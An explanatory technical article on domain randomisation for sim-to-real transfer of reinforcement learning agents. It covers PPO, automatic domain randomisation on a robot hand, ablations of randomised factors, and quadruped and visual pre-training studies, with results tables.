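# What deep reinforcement learning agents learn from domain randomisation, and how robust it makes them

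## What is domain randomisation, and how does it train an agent?

Domain randomisation is a way of training neural networks in simulation so that they keep working outside it. The network trains on many simulated scenes, each with its appearance and physical constants drawn at random. Tables vary in colour, objects in weight, and motors in how long they take to respond. The hope is that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world will look like one more variation (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*). Roboticists have used the method on arms, drones and humanoid hands, and it is still a current topic, covered in part of the monograph *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026).

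A randomised agent is one trained with domain randomisation. Its natural comparison is a standard agent, which is identical except that it was trained in a simulator that never changes.

### Agents, policies and returns

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Time runs in discrete steps. At each timestep $t$ the agent receives the state $s_t$ of its environment, takes an action $a_t$, and then gets a reward $r_{t+1}$ and the next state. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The policy $\pi(a_t|s_t)$ is the rule by which the agent acts, and it assigns a probability to every action in every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

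$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$.

Often the agent does not receive the full state, and the task is then called partially observable. For example, a robot arm can block the camera's view of the object it is reaching for, and no camera shows how heavy an object is. The agent's network can process images with convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image so that the same filter responds to an edge or a patch of colour wherever it appears. It can also include recurrent layers, which carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from one timestep to the next so that the network can use what it observed earlier in the episode.

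Policy-gradient methods train such a network by running it, seeing how each action turned out, and shifting the weights so that the better actions become more probable. "Better" needs a baseline. A second output of the network, the value function, predicts the return from each state, and the advantage $A_t$ measures how far the actual outcome beat that prediction. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method of this family, adds a brake. It compares the new policy's probability for an action with the old policy's, as a ratio $\rho_t$, and maximises the average of a capped score $L_t$ over timesteps:

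$$L_t=\begin{cases}A_t\cdot\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if the action beat the prediction } (A_t\ge 0)\\ A_t\cdot\max(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if it fell short } (A_t<0)\end{cases}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the objective gives no further reward for making a good action more than 20% more probable than before, or a bad action more than 20% less probable. This limits how far one lucky batch of episodes can move the policy. Full PPO also trains the value function to predict the observed returns and adds a bonus for varied choices, which helps the agent explore.

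### The reality gap

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained each policy on about 100 million samples, which a 100-core cluster simulated in roughly eight hours. At their control step of 0.04 seconds, a single real arm would have needed about 46 days of continuous motion to collect that many samples, and an untrained policy's movements could damage expensive hardware.

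Researchers who train agents in simulators face the reality gap, the differences between a simulator and the real world that make trained agents perform worse in the real world. Tobin and colleagues list effects that physics simulators of the time left out, such as gear backlash, wear and parts that bend, and note that rendered images lack the richness and noise of real ones. When Peng and colleagues sent the same target trajectory to a well-known robot arm and to its simulated copy, the two moved quite differently, and the mismatch varied from joint to joint.

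An older experiment shows how a controller can come to depend on something that exists only in the simulator. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) used a genetic algorithm, not reinforcement learning, to evolve small recurrent networks that steered a two-wheeled robot. In a simulator without noise, one network avoided obstacles by turning exactly ninety degrees every time, so that it circled the room for ever. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so its path drifted, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot ran into things.

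Too much noise also did harm. With sensor and motor noise at twice the measured level, another network learned to approach a lamp by relying on random jumps in its sensor readings to push it forward, and on the quieter real robot it mostly jittered from side to side. Jakobi and colleagues marked each controller out of ten for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. The averages for obstacle avoidance were 6.2 with no noise, 8.0 with the measured level and 6.8 with double; for light seeking they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The marks are subjective and come from five runs per condition, but both tasks show the same pattern. This result is somewhat at odds with domain randomisation, whose practitioners usually want the simulator to vary more than reality does, but the 1995 experiment changed only the strength of momentary noise and did not vary lasting properties from one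 episode to the next.

Other ways to deal with the gap include fine-tuning, system identification and domain adaptation. Fine-tuning continues the training on the real robot. Jakobi and colleagues describe an early example, in which Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi evolved controllers that transferred badly from simulation but worked after a few more generations on the physical machine. This can be effective, but it takes robot time and lets a half-trained agent experiment on hardware. System identification tunes the simulator until it behaves like the robot. Tobin and colleagues call this time-consuming and error-prone. Tuning also cannot add an effect that the simulator does not model. Domain adaptation trains the network to produce similar internal features for simulated and real inputs, or translates images from one domain into the other.

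All of these need data from the real world. Domain randomisation needs none for training, which is most of its appeal, but it can be combined with these methods. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) first calibrated the simulated hand against recorded joint positions. They then randomised it using automatic domain randomisation, which widens the random ranges when the agent performs well enough. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes earlier work that combines randomisation and real data more closely, by repeatedly adjusting the distribution of simulators until behaviour in simulation matches behaviour on the robot.

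### The objective and one training loop

Write $\mu$ for the full set of simulator parameters that can vary (masses, friction, colours and so on) and $\rho_\mu$ for the distribution from which the trainer draws them. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return for one fixed $\mu$. Domain randomisation maximises the average over all of them, which Peng and colleagues write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho_\mu}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau|\pi,\mu)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right]\right]$$

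Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The inner expectation is the expected return in one simulator, and the outer one averages over simulators. Because the objective is an average, a policy that maximises it may still fail badly at some rare $\mu$ if that allows enough extra reward at the common ones.

In their experiment, for example, a seven-jointed Fetch arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. The reward was −1 for every timestep the puck was off target and 0 otherwise. Training repeated the following loop.

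1. The program draws a target position and a set of simulator parameters: the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of each joint, the mass, friction and damping of the puck, the height of the table and the gains of the motor controller. Together with the settings for delay and sensor noise, these came to 95 randomised parameters.
2. It puts the puck at a random spot and runs the current policy for 100 control steps, about four seconds. The policy does not receive the drawn values.
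3. It stores the states, actions and rewards, with a record of the parameters that produced them.
4. The learning algorithm takes a batch of 128 stored episodes, estimates how the policy should change to earn more, and updates the weights.
5. The program draws new parameters and starts again. Each policy went through about 8,000 updates.

Peng and colleagues used recurrent deterministic policy gradient, which reuses old episodes. They combined it with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed push as a successful push to wherever the puck ended up. With PPO, step 4 would use freshly collected episodes instead, and the rest of the loop would stay the same. Peng and colleagues also gave the true values of $\mu$ to the value function, but not to the policy. The value function is used only in training, so the real robot doesn't need these values.

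This experiment redrew some random values more often than others. Masses and friction stayed fixed for a whole episode, whereas sensor noise changed at every timestep. The extra delay varied on both timescales. The program drew it afresh before each action from an exponential distribution, but the rate of that distribution stayed fixed within an episode, so the average extra delay was one millisecond in some episodes and eight in others. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish more generally between environment parameters sampled once per trial, such as an object's mass, and noise that occurs at each timestep, such as a gust of wind. An agent can work out a lasting property from its effects and use that knowledge for the rest of the episode. Past independent noise doesn't help it predict later noise, so it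 can only act in a way that tolerates the noise.

### Visual and dynamics randomisation

Visual randomisation changes colours, textures, lighting or the camera, while dynamics randomisation changes physical properties such as mass, friction or delay. Both fit the objective above, but they require a network to learn different things.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes the visual case. The simulator renders an image $o(x,e)$ from a relevant property $x$, such as an object's position, and an irrelevant property $e$, such as its texture. Training minimises the network's error averaged over both. If the correct answer $y$ does not depend on $e$, the easiest way to be right across all textures is to give answers that do not depend on texture either. Visual randomisation therefore pushes a network towards ignoring the irrelevant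 properties that vary.

Friction does not fit this scheme, because the right push on a slippery table differs from the right push on a rough one. Here the agent has to find an action that is tolerable on both, or else find out which table it faces. (The border is not perfectly clean. Moving the camera counts as visual randomisation, but it also changes which pixel corresponds to which point on the table, so a network that ignored it altogether would misplace the object.)

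The first well-known visual case, by Tobin and colleagues, was an object detector rather than a reinforcement learning agent. It was a convolutional network that learned from labelled examples to turn one camera image into the coordinates of a block. For every training image, the simulator drew new textures for the table, the floor, the robot and all objects, choosing among plain colours, gradients and checker patterns with no attempt at realism. It also varied the lamps, the camera position and the clutter on the table. The training data included no real photographs of the scene, yet the detector located objects in real images to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. An off-the-shelf motion planner then used its estimates to grasp the target in 38 of 40 attempts. Tobin and colleagues cite an earlier policy that mapped images straight to controls, by Sadeghi and Levine, who trained a drone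 to avoid collisions in simulated scenes with varied textures and flew it in real corridors. That network had started from weights pretrained on real photographs, and the task needed less precision.

The corresponding landmark for dynamics randomisation is Peng and colleagues' work on a robot arm that pushes a puck. Their recurrent policy, trained with randomisation, succeeded in 91% of simulated episodes and 89% of 28 real ones. A policy with neither recurrent layers nor randomisation failed all ten of its real trials. Adding randomisation without recurrence raised real success to 67%. Antonova and colleagues had earlier randomised friction and delay to teach a real robot to pivot an object in its gripper, using a network without memory.

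### An invented example with two kinds of friction

The following example uses made-up numbers to show what kind of policy earns a high average reward. An agent pushes a puck on a table that is slippery in half of the episodes and rough in the other half, and it cannot tell which by looking. Four policies are possible.

| Policy | Slippery | Rough | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for the slippery table | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
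| Specialist for the rough table | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Compromise: one medium push for both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tester: nudge the puck first, then push to suit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A network without memory chooses each action from the current observation alone. It can nudge the puck, but at the next step it has no record of how hard it nudged or how far the puck slid, so it cannot carry out the fourth policy, the tester, unless a single observation reveals the friction. We assume here that none does. Of the other three policies, the compromise has the highest average score, so training produces an agent that copes with both tables but excels on neither. A network with a recurrent layer can carry out the tester policy. The nudge lowers its score by 0.1, but the resulting 0.9 is still the highest of the four.

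The result also depends on how often each table appears in training. If the slippery one has probability $p$, its specialist averages $0.2+0.8p$, which is higher than the compromise's average when $p$ is above 0.625 and higher than the tester's when $p$ is above 0.875. A trainer who draws slippery tables nine times in ten will therefore get an agent that treats every table as slippery, because that agent has the highest average in training.

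Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analyse the general problem in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. In the simplest version, the simulator is a set of $M$ environments. Each episode uses one of them at random, and the agent is not told which. They assume that the real world is one of the $M$ and measure how far a policy's return there falls short of the best possible. In the example, the tester falls short by 0.1 and the compromise by 0.3.

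Part of their argument assumes that some policy falls short by at most $C$ in each of the $M$ environments, so its shortfalls add up to at most $MC$. The policy with the best average has the smallest total shortfall, so its total is also at most $MC$. Since no shortfall can be negative, its shortfall in any single environment, including the real one, is at most $MC$ too. Maximising the average therefore gives some protection in each environment, but the protection weakens as the number of environments grows.

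Memory helps a policy achieve a small $C$. When every two environments differ by some minimum amount in the outcome of at least one action, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that behaves like the tester. It goes to the informative situations, rules out environments that do not fit, and then acts optimally for the one that is left. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best randomised policy's loss then grows only as a power of $\log H$. Without that minimum difference, the loss can grow roughly as $\sqrt{H}$, but the loss per step still shrinks as episodes get longer. In the worst case, the loss of a policy without memory stays proportional to $H$.

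These results describe the exact optimum of the randomised objective. Training may stop well short of it, and a real table may not match any of the simulated ones. When the parameters vary continuously, the guarantee also requires a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator close to reality, so it depends on the chosen ranges. Experiments are needed to show whether actual networks learn to test and adapt, as the optimal policy would.

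### Why success rates are not enough

The two specialists in the example do opposite things but have the same average score, 0.6. Someone who saw only that score could not tell them apart or predict which would fail on a given table. In a test on slippery tables alone, one of them would even score higher than the tester.

Something similar happened on the real arm. Peng and colleagues trained two randomised policies that had access to past observations, one through a recurrent layer and the other through a list of the last eight states and actions. Their success rates were similar in simulation, at 91% and 87%, but on the robot the recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials and the other in 70% of 20. This difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it may be partly due to chance, but one could not have predicted it from the simulated scores. Those scores also don't show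 what either network had learned from its history.

More tests help if someone thinks of the right ones, but they don't show how the agent works internally. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) therefore combined tests under changed conditions with inspection of the agents themselves. They used PPO to train agents on two simulated robot arms, with and without visual randomisation, then examined which parts of the image affected the agents' actions, what their filters responded to and how much they relied on recurrence. Using both approaches matters because inspection tools can also mislead. Some of the saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that most affect the output, were made by blurring one patch of the image at a time. Certain agents confused the blurred patch with the target they were meant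 to reach, so their maps showed a reaction to the blur itself. Dai and colleagues replaced the blur with a patch from an average image, and said that comparison with measured performance had helped them find and fix the fault.

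## What should be randomised, and how widely?

Domain randomisation trains an agent to perform well on average over a distribution of simulators. The trainer defines that distribution by choosing which properties vary and setting a range for each. Ranges that are too narrow may leave out the real world, while ranges that are too wide can make the task so hard that the agent learns it badly or not at all. Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI designed automatic domain randomisation (ADR) to take over the work of choosing ranges, which had taken their team months on an earlier robot-hand project. In that project, the team set ranges by hand, trained the agent, tried it on the robot and adjusted the ranges again.

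### How ADR sets the ranges

ADR starts from a single simulator. For the policy that controls the hand, this is the version calibrated against the real hardware. Each parameter $\lambda_i$, such as the size of the object or the strength of gravity, has a lower boundary $\phi_i^L$ and an upper boundary $\phi_i^H$. The two begin at the same value, and the program always draws $\lambda_i$ uniformly between them. Some episodes are ordinary training episodes, with every parameter drawn from its current range. The others, chosen with a fixed probability, are boundary tests:

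1. The program picks one parameter at random and tosses a coin to choose its lower or upper boundary.
2. It fixes the parameter at that boundary and draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. It runs the policy and stores the score for that boundary. For the hand, the score is the number of goals reached in the episode.
4. When a boundary has collected enough scores, the program averages them and clears the store.
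5. If the average reaches an upper threshold $t_H$, the program moves the boundary outwards by a fixed step. If the average is at or below a lower threshold $t_L$, it moves the boundary inwards. Otherwise the boundary stays where it is.

Suppose a cube's width varies between 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres (the numbers are invented). The program sets the width to exactly 5.6 in a series of test episodes. If the policy does well in them, the upper limit rises to 5.7, and later tests use that width. For the hand policy, the test episodes also serve as training data.

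Each test holds one parameter at its extreme and draws the others at random, so many parameters are rarely extreme at once, and averaging over a series of tests can hide a combination that the policy handles badly. The final ranges also reflect what the policy can handle, which need not match how much the real world varies. For example, a parameter's range can grow quickly just because the parameter hardly affects the score.

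Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of the whole distribution by its entropy per parameter:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters and the logarithm is natural, so the unit is nats per dimension. $\mathcal{H}$ is the average logarithm of the widths, and $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ is their geometric mean. Doubling every range adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, to $\mathcal{H}$. A negative value means only that the geometric mean is less than 1 in the program's units, so differences between two values are more informative than the values themselves. The measure gives every parameter the same weight, whether or not it matters for the task.

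By the end of training, the ranges could be very wide. Gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the block's mass from 23 to 179 grams.

### Results on the real hand

In the first test task, block reorientation, a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation, after which it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets in a row. Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy 10 trials on the real hand and 500 in simulation. They ran all the simulated trials with the older, hand-tuned ranges, so that every policy faced the same test.

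| Policy | Training time (days) | Entropy (nats per dimension) | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | 13.78 | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| ADR (Small) | 0.64 | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| ADR (Medium) | 4.37 | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| ADR (Large) | 13.76 | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| ADR (XL) | longer, larger scale | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 |
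| ADR (XXL) | longer, larger scale | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

The fair comparison is between manual ranges and ADR (Large), which shared the same network, settings, computing power and training time. In simulation the manual policy was slightly ahead. On the real hand it averaged 2.7 successes against 13.3, a difference of nearly three standard errors. The entropy figures imply that the typical ADR range was at least 1.6 times as wide. (The figure for the manual policy is an upper limit. To find it, they ran ADR on the finished policy without training it further and noted where the ranges stopped growing.)

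The other rows are harder to interpret. Small, Medium and Large are snapshots of one training run, so the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. XL and XXL had both more time and more computing power. Real-world success rises with entropy down the ADR rows, but we can't separate the effect of breadth from that of extra training using this table.

The manual ranges were also at a disadvantage, because the team had tuned them for an earlier version of the hand and simulator and did not retune them. A policy trained with these ranges averaged 18.8 successes on the earlier setup but only 4.0 on the new one. ADR (Large) therefore did much better than outdated manual ranges, but not better than manual ranges had done on the setup they were tuned for. Only ADR (XXL) averaged well above 18.8, and with 10 trials per policy its lead is only about 1.6 standard errors. The result is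 still useful, because hardware changes often and ADR avoided another round of manual tuning.

The second task was a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out the turns with one hand. The test scramble needed 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, so a full solve counted as 43 successes. In most runs, sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces, and cameras tracked only its position and orientation.

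| Policy | How face angles were measured | Mean successes | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR (XL) | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR (XXL) | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR (XXL) | cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best result, 20%, was two trials out of ten. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full scramble. The first two policies trained for the same two weeks with the same resources, and neither got halfway through it. ADR roughly doubled the number of successes in that comparison, but the larger gains came only from the long runs. Akkaya and colleagues trained the cube policy for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and changed the network, the simulator and ADR itself during that time.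 The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Ten trials of a policy trained this way can show that the system works, but not how much of its success is due to ADR.

Randomisation made a large difference to the separate network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. Without randomisation, its orientation error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. Manual randomisation reduced the error on real images to 7.8 degrees, and ADR reduced it only slightly more, to 7.5.

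### Wide from the start, or wider step by step?

ADR might help only because it finds good ranges, in which case one could train a new policy directly on its final ranges. Akkaya and colleagues tried this on the block task. They fixed the ranges that ADR had reached at the Small, Medium, Large and XL stages, and trained new policies from scratch on each set for equal lengths of time. They then compared these policies with an ordinary ADR run, using the same simulated test for all.

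The policy trained with ADR reached high scores much sooner than any policy trained on fixed ranges, and wider fixed ranges made training slower. This suggests that widening the ranges gradually is useful in itself. An untrained policy that drops the block in almost every simulator receives little reward to learn from, whereas a policy that can already handle one simulator needs to improve only slightly each time the ranges widen. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that for hard enough tasks, training on wide ranges from scratch would fail. They ran the comparison with fixed ranges only in simulation, so it shows faster learning but not better transfer to a real robot.

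### Which properties matter?

Widening the range of every property takes a lot of computing, so it would help to know which properties are worth varying. An ablation, an experiment that switches off parts of the training recipe to see what depends on them, can help to find out. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a large ablation on vision-language-action models, which are large networks, built on language models, that take a camera image and a written instruction and output robot movements.

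The models in this part of the study learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. For each of five two-armed tasks, such as stacking bowls or pressing a bell, Jin and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations in simulation and trained the network to reproduce them. They repeated this with different factors randomised and tested each version on a real robot, without further training, using various tablecloths, lamps, objects, clutter and object positions. The whole study included more than 10,000 real-world trials. The averages below are calculated from their results, weighting each task equally.

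| What varied in training | Average real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera and irrelevant objects | 28.4% |
| Table height, camera and lighting | 30.8% |
| Table height, camera and background | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

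Varying table height and camera position, the two spatial factors, helped more than varying any aspect of appearance. This was true for most tasks but not all. In the hammer task, for example, varying the lighting helped as much as varying the camera position. Varying appearance still helped when the spatial factors were also varied, and the best version varied all five factors.

A likely reason is that with a fixed camera and table, a network can learn to map positions in the image directly to joint angles. This mapping fails if the real camera is mounted slightly differently from the simulated one. If the camera and table vary, the network has to judge where the object is relative to the arm, whereas varying a texture only teaches it to ignore the texture. However, the ranking depends on the chosen ranges, since a factor that barely varies in training can't help much. It also depends on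 the tests, and moving the robot between rooms with very different lighting might have produced a different ranking.

How often the simulator changed also made a difference. In the comparison above, each factor stayed fixed during an episode. When Jin and colleagues instead redrew the camera position at every frame, average real-world success rose from 20.8% to 26.7%. Doing the same with background textures raised it from 15.4% to 21.0%, and with lighting by less than one percentage point. They kept table height and clutter fixed within each episode because changing them partway through would have disrupted the task. Frequent changes suit a model that chooses its movements from the current image alone, as this one did. An agent with memory can use a property that stays constant, such as an object's mass, so frequent changes may not suit it.

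More realistic rendering, like randomisation, raised real-world success, although the gain from medium to high realism was small. Tobin and colleagues' detector worked without realistic images, so realism is evidently not required, but the newer results suggest it is still worth having.

Jin and colleagues ran one experiment with reinforcement learning. They took models trained by imitation in an unvaried simulator, whose real-world success rate averaged 5.6%, and continued training them by trial and error. This raised the average to 33.4% without randomisation and to 42.8% with it. Randomisation therefore added 9.4 points, compared with almost 28 from reinforcement learning alone. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from practice, because an agent that acts for itself gets into many positions that 100 demonstrations never contained. The experiment turned all the randomisation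 on or off together, so the ranking of individual factors rests on imitation learning and may differ for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### A quadruped that needed no dynamics randomisation

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* casts doubt on wide randomisation of physical properties. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train a four-legged robot, Laikago, to trot and pace in a simulator with fixed physics. The policy, a small network without memory, took six to eight hours to train on one graphics processor and worked on the real robot without adaptation.

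Xie and colleagues measured how much disturbance these standard agents could take before falling within ten seconds. In simulation, the trotting policies coped with 9 extra kilograms on average and with a control delay of 17 milliseconds. On the real robot, the one trotting policy they tested coped with 10 kilograms and 16 milliseconds. The real system's delay was below 4 milliseconds and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was accurate to about 5%, so the policy already had a comfortable margin. Other results transferred less well. The pacing policies carried 20 extra kilograms in simulation but 8 on the real robot, and both gaits climbed much steeper slopes in simulation than in reality.

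Earlier researchers had trained the same robot model on similar gaits and found that direct transfer failed. Xie and colleagues traced the disagreement to two design choices. One was whether the policy received an estimate of the body's velocity. Without it, the pacing robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell over. The other was the stiffness of the motor controller, which turns the policy's target angle $j_d$ for a joint into a torque:

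$$\tau=k_p(j_d-j)-k_d\,\dot{j}$$

Here $j$ is the actual angle, $\dot{j}$ is its rate of change, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed gains. With a low $k_p$ of 40, the joint lags far behind its target, so the policy in effect sets a force, and the leg gives way if it hits the ground early. With a $k_p$ of 160, the joint follows its target closely and pushes hard against anything unexpected. The stiff robot sometimes kicked backwards because a foot had not landed at the expected time.

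They then tested whether dynamics randomisation could compensate for the less suitable designs. They varied mass by 20%, inertia by 50%, the motor gain by 20 units either way, and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. The numbers below are the largest disturbances withstood in simulation, averaged over three trained policies.

| Policy | Extra mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | On the real robot |
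|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 | 17 | 43 | succeeds |
| Pace, no velocity input | 18 | 12 | 22 | fails |
| Pace, no velocity input, randomised | 9 | 38 | 13 | fails |
| Trot, original design | 9 | 17 | 50 | succeeds |
| Trot, stiff motors | 18 | 17 | 18 | fails |
| Trot, stiff motors, randomised | 8 | 41 | 12 | fails |

Randomisation greatly increased tolerance to delay, but it did not enable either design to transfer from simulation to the real robot. In the pacing case, it halved the extra mass that the robot could carry, although mass was one of the randomised properties. (The stiff trotting policies' drop from 18 to 8 kilograms means little, because they varied widely in this test, with a standard deviation of 12 kilograms.) The agents had apparently lost carrying capacity in exchange for a tolerance to delay that the real robot did not need.

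Randomisation was useful when it targeted a real weakness. Xie and colleagues kept the good design and varied only delay, up to 20 milliseconds. The resulting policy tolerated 32 milliseconds of delay, both in simulation and on the robot, compared with 17 for policies trained without randomisation. They advise testing a policy in simulation first, finding the errors it is sensitive to, and randomising only those. They expect the right choice of what to randomise to depend on the robot, and cite another quadruped, the Minitaur, whose control delay was large enough to need randomisation.

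This seems to conflict with the robot hand results, where wider ranges went with better transfer, but two differences could explain it. A rigid walking robot can be measured fairly accurately, while the many small contacts inside a Rubik's cube cannot, so the hand had a much larger gap between simulation and reality to cross. The hand's policy also had a recurrent layer, which Akkaya and colleagues later probed for signs that it identified the simulator it was in. The quadruped's policy had no memory, so when it could not observe a property directly, it had little choice but to compromise across the wider range of values.

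### Noisier gradients

Wide randomisation also makes learning harder. If the physics differs from one batch of experience to the next, an action that earned a high return in one batch may do badly in another, so the gradient estimates vary more and the policy improves less reliably.

Zhao and Hospedales (2021), in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*, measured how the width of randomisation affects performance. They trained simulated walking robots with PPO and controlled the width of all ranges with a single number from 0 to 1. At the widest setting, gravity varied by up to 25% either way, friction by 30% and the robot's mass by 50%. Wind and starting position also varied. As the ranges widened, return in training fell steadily, while return in a separate test environment rose and then fell. Some variety prepared the agents for the new environment,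 but beyond a certain width they no longer learned to walk well enough to benefit from it.

Their remedy is to train several agents at once, each in its own randomly drawn simulator, and to make them imitate one another. Agent $i$ minimises the loss

$$L_i=L_{\text{PPO},i}+\frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot|s)\big)\right]$$

where $K$ is the number of agents and $L_{\text{PPO},i}$ is the PPO loss, low when the agent does well in its own simulator. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It penalises agent $i$ for choosing actions with different probabilities from its peers in the states that it visits, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each agent learns from experience in one simulator at a time, which is more consistent,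 and picks up what the others have learned through the penalty. The agents draw new simulators at every iteration, and any of them can serve as the final policy.

With just two agents, test return stayed stable at training widths well beyond 0.5, whereas ordinary PPO's fell rapidly after that point. Return in training fell about equally for both methods, so the benefit was in generalisation. Zhao and Hospedales also found less variable gradients in the two tasks where they measured them. The two agents together used as many simulated steps per update as the single PPO agent, so the gain did not come from more data. Discouraging sudden policy changes does not fully explain the gain either, at least in the humanoid task, where an agent penalised for departing from its own previous policy did worse. Adding more agents does not always help, because each has less experience to learn from when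 the total number of steps is fixed. The study covers five simulated tasks with eight runs each, and it reports its gains as curves rather than as numbers that could be compared directly with other methods.

### Visual variety slows learning too

Visual randomisation adds a further difficulty because the agent has to learn what to look at and how to act at the same time, from the same weak reward signal. Amiranashvili, Argus and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training of Deep RL Agents for Improved Learning under Domain Randomization*, give the example of a simulated arm stacking one small cube on another. An existing method succeeded in 90% of attempts, but only 48% when the scene had randomly coloured backgrounds, although the stacking itself was no harder.

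Amiranashvili and colleagues therefore trained the part of the network that processes images before starting reinforcement learning. A simulator can render the same moment twice, once with random colours and camera settings and once in a plain standard version. They trained a network to turn the randomised images into the plain version, and also to predict the next plain image from the chosen action. The first half of this network, the encoder, compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and the second half draws the plain image from them. For the plain image to be correct, the encoder has to keep the positions of objects, but it can discard their random colours. They then removed the second half and used the encoder as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which continued to adjust it. Freezing the encoder instead made the results worse.

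On the stacking task, pre-training raised simulated success by 29 percentage points over the version that reached 48% with gradually increasing visual randomisation, and by 60 points over a version without the gradual increase. Pre-training took 250,000 simulated steps, against about 10 million for learning to stack. On a real arm with six backgrounds, the pre-trained policy succeeded in 60% of attempts and the one without pre-training in 15%. The pre-trained policy failed on red, blue and black backgrounds, which resembled the cubes or the gripper. Even an encoder that ignores the background has to find the edges of objects, which these colours made difficult.

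Amiranashvili and colleagues also tested six standard control tasks with random textures and slightly varied cameras, where a perfect score is close to 1,000. Two existing reinforcement learning methods averaged about 430 and 470 across the tasks, and the pre-trained version of the first averaged about 700. The pre-trained version beat both methods on all six tasks, and the comparison included its pre-training steps. Each result comes from only three training runs, though, and even the pre-trained agent scored just 227 on a simulated running robot.

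### Over-cautious policies

Even when training goes well, a policy that must work in many conditions may do worse in any particular one. Xie and colleagues' trotting robot reached 1.1 metres per second without dynamics randomisation but only 0.9 with it. Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, describe the same problem in a newer training method for quadrupeds. Wider ranges led to lower returns at the end of training, and the robots walked with their bodies closer to the ground. When a policy does not know the friction or the load, a low, careful gait may be the best compromise, even though a less cautious one would perform better on firm ground.

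Xiao and colleagues try to recover some of this performance in two stages. First they train an ideal policy in a simulator with fixed physics, together with a model that predicts what the robot will sense next. Then they train the final policy with full dynamics randomisation, giving it the ideal policy's action and the predicted result as extra inputs. These inputs represent how the robot would move under ideal conditions, and the final policy learns through reinforcement learning how closely to follow them. Because the prediction is unreliable in conditions the model was not trained on, they shrink it towards zero when the model's estimate of its own uncertainty is high.

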